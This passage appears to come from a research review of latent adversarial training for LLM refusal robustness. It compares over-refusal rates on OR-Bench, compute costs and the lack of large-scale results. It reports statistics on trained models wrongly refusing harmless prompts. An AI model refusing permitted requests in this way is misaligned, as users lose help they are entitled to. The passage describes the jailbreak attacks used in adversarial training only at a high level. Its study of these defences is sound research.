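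The models also came from different training runs. Chen and colleagues trained their own version of targeted LAT with low-rank adapters. Their harmful prompts came partly from OR-Bench's collection of toxic requests, and learning to refuse those may have made the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble them. They also trained on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, none of which appear in the test. They don't make clear whether the competing methods were trained on these prompts too. If only the target-free method was, part of its lower refusal rate would come from the data rather than the adversary.

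The table gives the percentage of OR-Bench prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.58 | 9.97 | 1.21 |
| Targeted LAT | 21.51 | 38.44 | 4.67 |
| ReFAT | 16.72 | 29.87 | 3.63 |
| DeepRefusal | 18.09 | 32.33 | 3.92 |
| DAT | 15.35 | 27.43 | 3.33 |
| Target-free | 12.48 | 19.52 | 4.15 |

Each competing method multiplied the original refusal rate by almost the same factor on all three models. Targeted LAT multiplied it by 3.86 on Llama-3, 3.86 on Mistral and 3.85 on Qwen. ReFAT multiplied it by 3.00 on all three, DeepRefusal by 3.24 and DAT by 2.75. Separate measurements on three different models would almost never agree this closely. Only the target-free method's multipliers vary as one would expect, at 2.24, 1.96 and 3.43. The competing methods' rates may have been measured on one model and scaled to the others,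 though Chen and colleagues don't mention any scaling and there may be another explanation. Until they explain the pattern, neither the 38.4% nor the target-free method's advantage over the others deserves much weight.

Some evidence suggests that targeted LAT increases over-refusal. Yi and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B refused 44.6% of pseudo-harmful prompts after targeted LAT, compared with 10% for the original model. Coalson and Hong found that their LAT models answered only 77.6% of harmless prompts on average.

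The XSTest result points the other way, since the released targeted model answered 98.0% of those prompts, slightly more than the original. But that test used only 100 prompts, and the original model answered nearly all of them. Yu and colleagues also took the compliance rates from graders fine-tuned to judge whether an answer is safe, and these graders may not spot refusals well. In their second check, ReFAT models refused at most six of 5,700 MMLU questions, but few exam questions sound dangerous enough to prompt a refusal.

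Training against harmful prompts would plausibly make a model refuse some harmless ones too. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that wrongly refused prompts lie in the boundary region between harmful and harmless prompts in the model's hidden states. An adversary that perturbs harmful prompts pushes some of them into this region, and training then teaches the model to refuse there. The paper proposes giving less weight in training to harmful examples that closely resemble wrongly refused prompts.

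The usual remedy is to put borderline prompts in the training data. Yu and colleagues added 150 XSTest examples to ReFAT's training set, with answers written by Llama-3. Coalson and Hong also included XSTest prompts, because training under repeated ablation could otherwise teach a model to refuse everything. Both the ReFAT and target-free studies tested on unseen prompts from the same collection they had trained on, so their models would probably refuse borderline prompts from elsewhere more often.

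### Counting passes and GPU-hours

Training compute is usually measured in passes through the model. A forward pass computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass computes gradients. Refusal training uses one of each per example. Targeted LAT adds a gradient search, which with ten steps uses ten more of each, for a total of about eleven.

| Training | Passes relative to refusal training (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Forward and backward passes (Yu and colleagues) |
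|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| R2D2 | 6,558 | 2,566 and 6 |
| Embedding-space adversary | 9 | 11 and 11 |
| Targeted LAT | 9 | 11 and 11 |
| ReFAT | not tested | 1.5 and 1 |

ReFAT's extra half pass computes the refusal feature. It runs 64 prompts every four steps, or 16 per step, which is half of the 32-example batch that Yu and colleagues used for Llama-3 and Mistral. They say that R2D2 takes 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, and that the embedding-space and latent methods take ten times as many. The passes in their table add up to ratios of about 1,000 and nine. The 1,700 figure matches the ratio for forward passes alone.

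The two studies' figures for R2D2 differ by a factor of five, since 2,572 passes is about 1,300 times what refusal training needs. Neither study explains the difference. Pass counts also overstate the GPU time R2D2 needs, because R2D2 can check many candidate attack strings in parallel, and the count by Sheshadri and colleagues ignores parallelism. By their count, R2D2 took over 700 times as many passes as targeted LAT on Llama-2, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

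The training takes little compute in absolute terms. Every run took under 12 hours, and R2D2 ran on eight GPUs, so it used less than 96 GPU-hours. Targeted LAT on a 7-billion-parameter model must then have used less than about three. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason for a developer of a model this size to choose ReFAT over targeted LAT. Compute matters more to researchers who want to sweep layers and perturbation budgets, since every setting needs another run.

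Chen and colleagues measure the time needed to construct a single perturbation. Targeted LAT took 0.85 seconds, ReFAT 0.24 seconds and target-free training 0.012 seconds. The last figure is the time for one search, about 0.8 seconds, divided by the 64 vectors it produces, so the whole search takes almost as long as constructing one targeted perturbation. The method saves time by running the 64 vectors side by side on one GPU, not by doing 64 times less arithmetic, and this needs about 64 times as much memory for the hidden states. Memory could be the tighter limit for a model that barely fits on its GPUs.

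He et al. estimate that eight steps of gradient search make up about two thirds of the computation in untargeted latent training, so the search is still the obvious place to save. Even eliminating its computation entirely would leave a third of the total. Searching on their smaller copy of the model saved about 20% of the computation per step, and the low-rank module brought the total saving to about 30%. Their defence trains only 0.0118% of the model's parameters, but computing the loss still requires running the full model, so the computation falls far less than the number of trainable parameters.

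### Nothing larger than 14 billion parameters

Sheshadri and colleagues list scale as a limitation because all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Two years later, the models in the September 2026 study *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* still have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and those that Chen and colleagues trained in October have 7 or 8 billion. The largest chat model trained with LAT in the studies covered here is Qwen2.5-14B, which Coalson and Hong used in their comparison.

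Nobody has measured how the compute needed for LAT grows with model size. The nearest evidence comes from adversarial training on text attacks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained Pythia models of several sizes to detect spam under GCG attacks, and recorded how much training each needed before the attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The number of training examples fell with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.42}$, so a model ten times larger needed about 38% as many. The compute per example grows roughly in proportion to model size, which suggests that a tenfold larger model needs about four times the total compute. As models grew, the defence needed less compute relative to pretraining.

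Those results may not carry over to LAT on chat models. A spam detector has only two possible outputs, so its trainer doesn't have to preserve its conversational ability or keep it from refusing requests. It is also unknown whether a 500-billion-parameter model would lose more or less than two points on MMLU, which a developer might care about more than the compute. The spam-detection experiments also suggest a risk in using a weaker adversary to save compute. When the trainers replaced GCG with a weaker random-token attack, no model of any size reached the target.

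No developer appears to have reported using LAT on a deployed or frontier model. This is weak evidence that none has used it, since companies publish few details of their safety training, and those details tend to cover other methods. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training on demonstrations of correct refusals, a fixed system prompt that reminds the model of the safety policy, and filters on its input.

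Researchers at large developers know the methods. All four people who developed ReFAT list an affiliation with Meta, and the team that built the targeted adversary included a researcher at Anthropic. But Sheshadri and colleagues describe their public chat demo as a model built to beat baselines with one technique, and "not a product".
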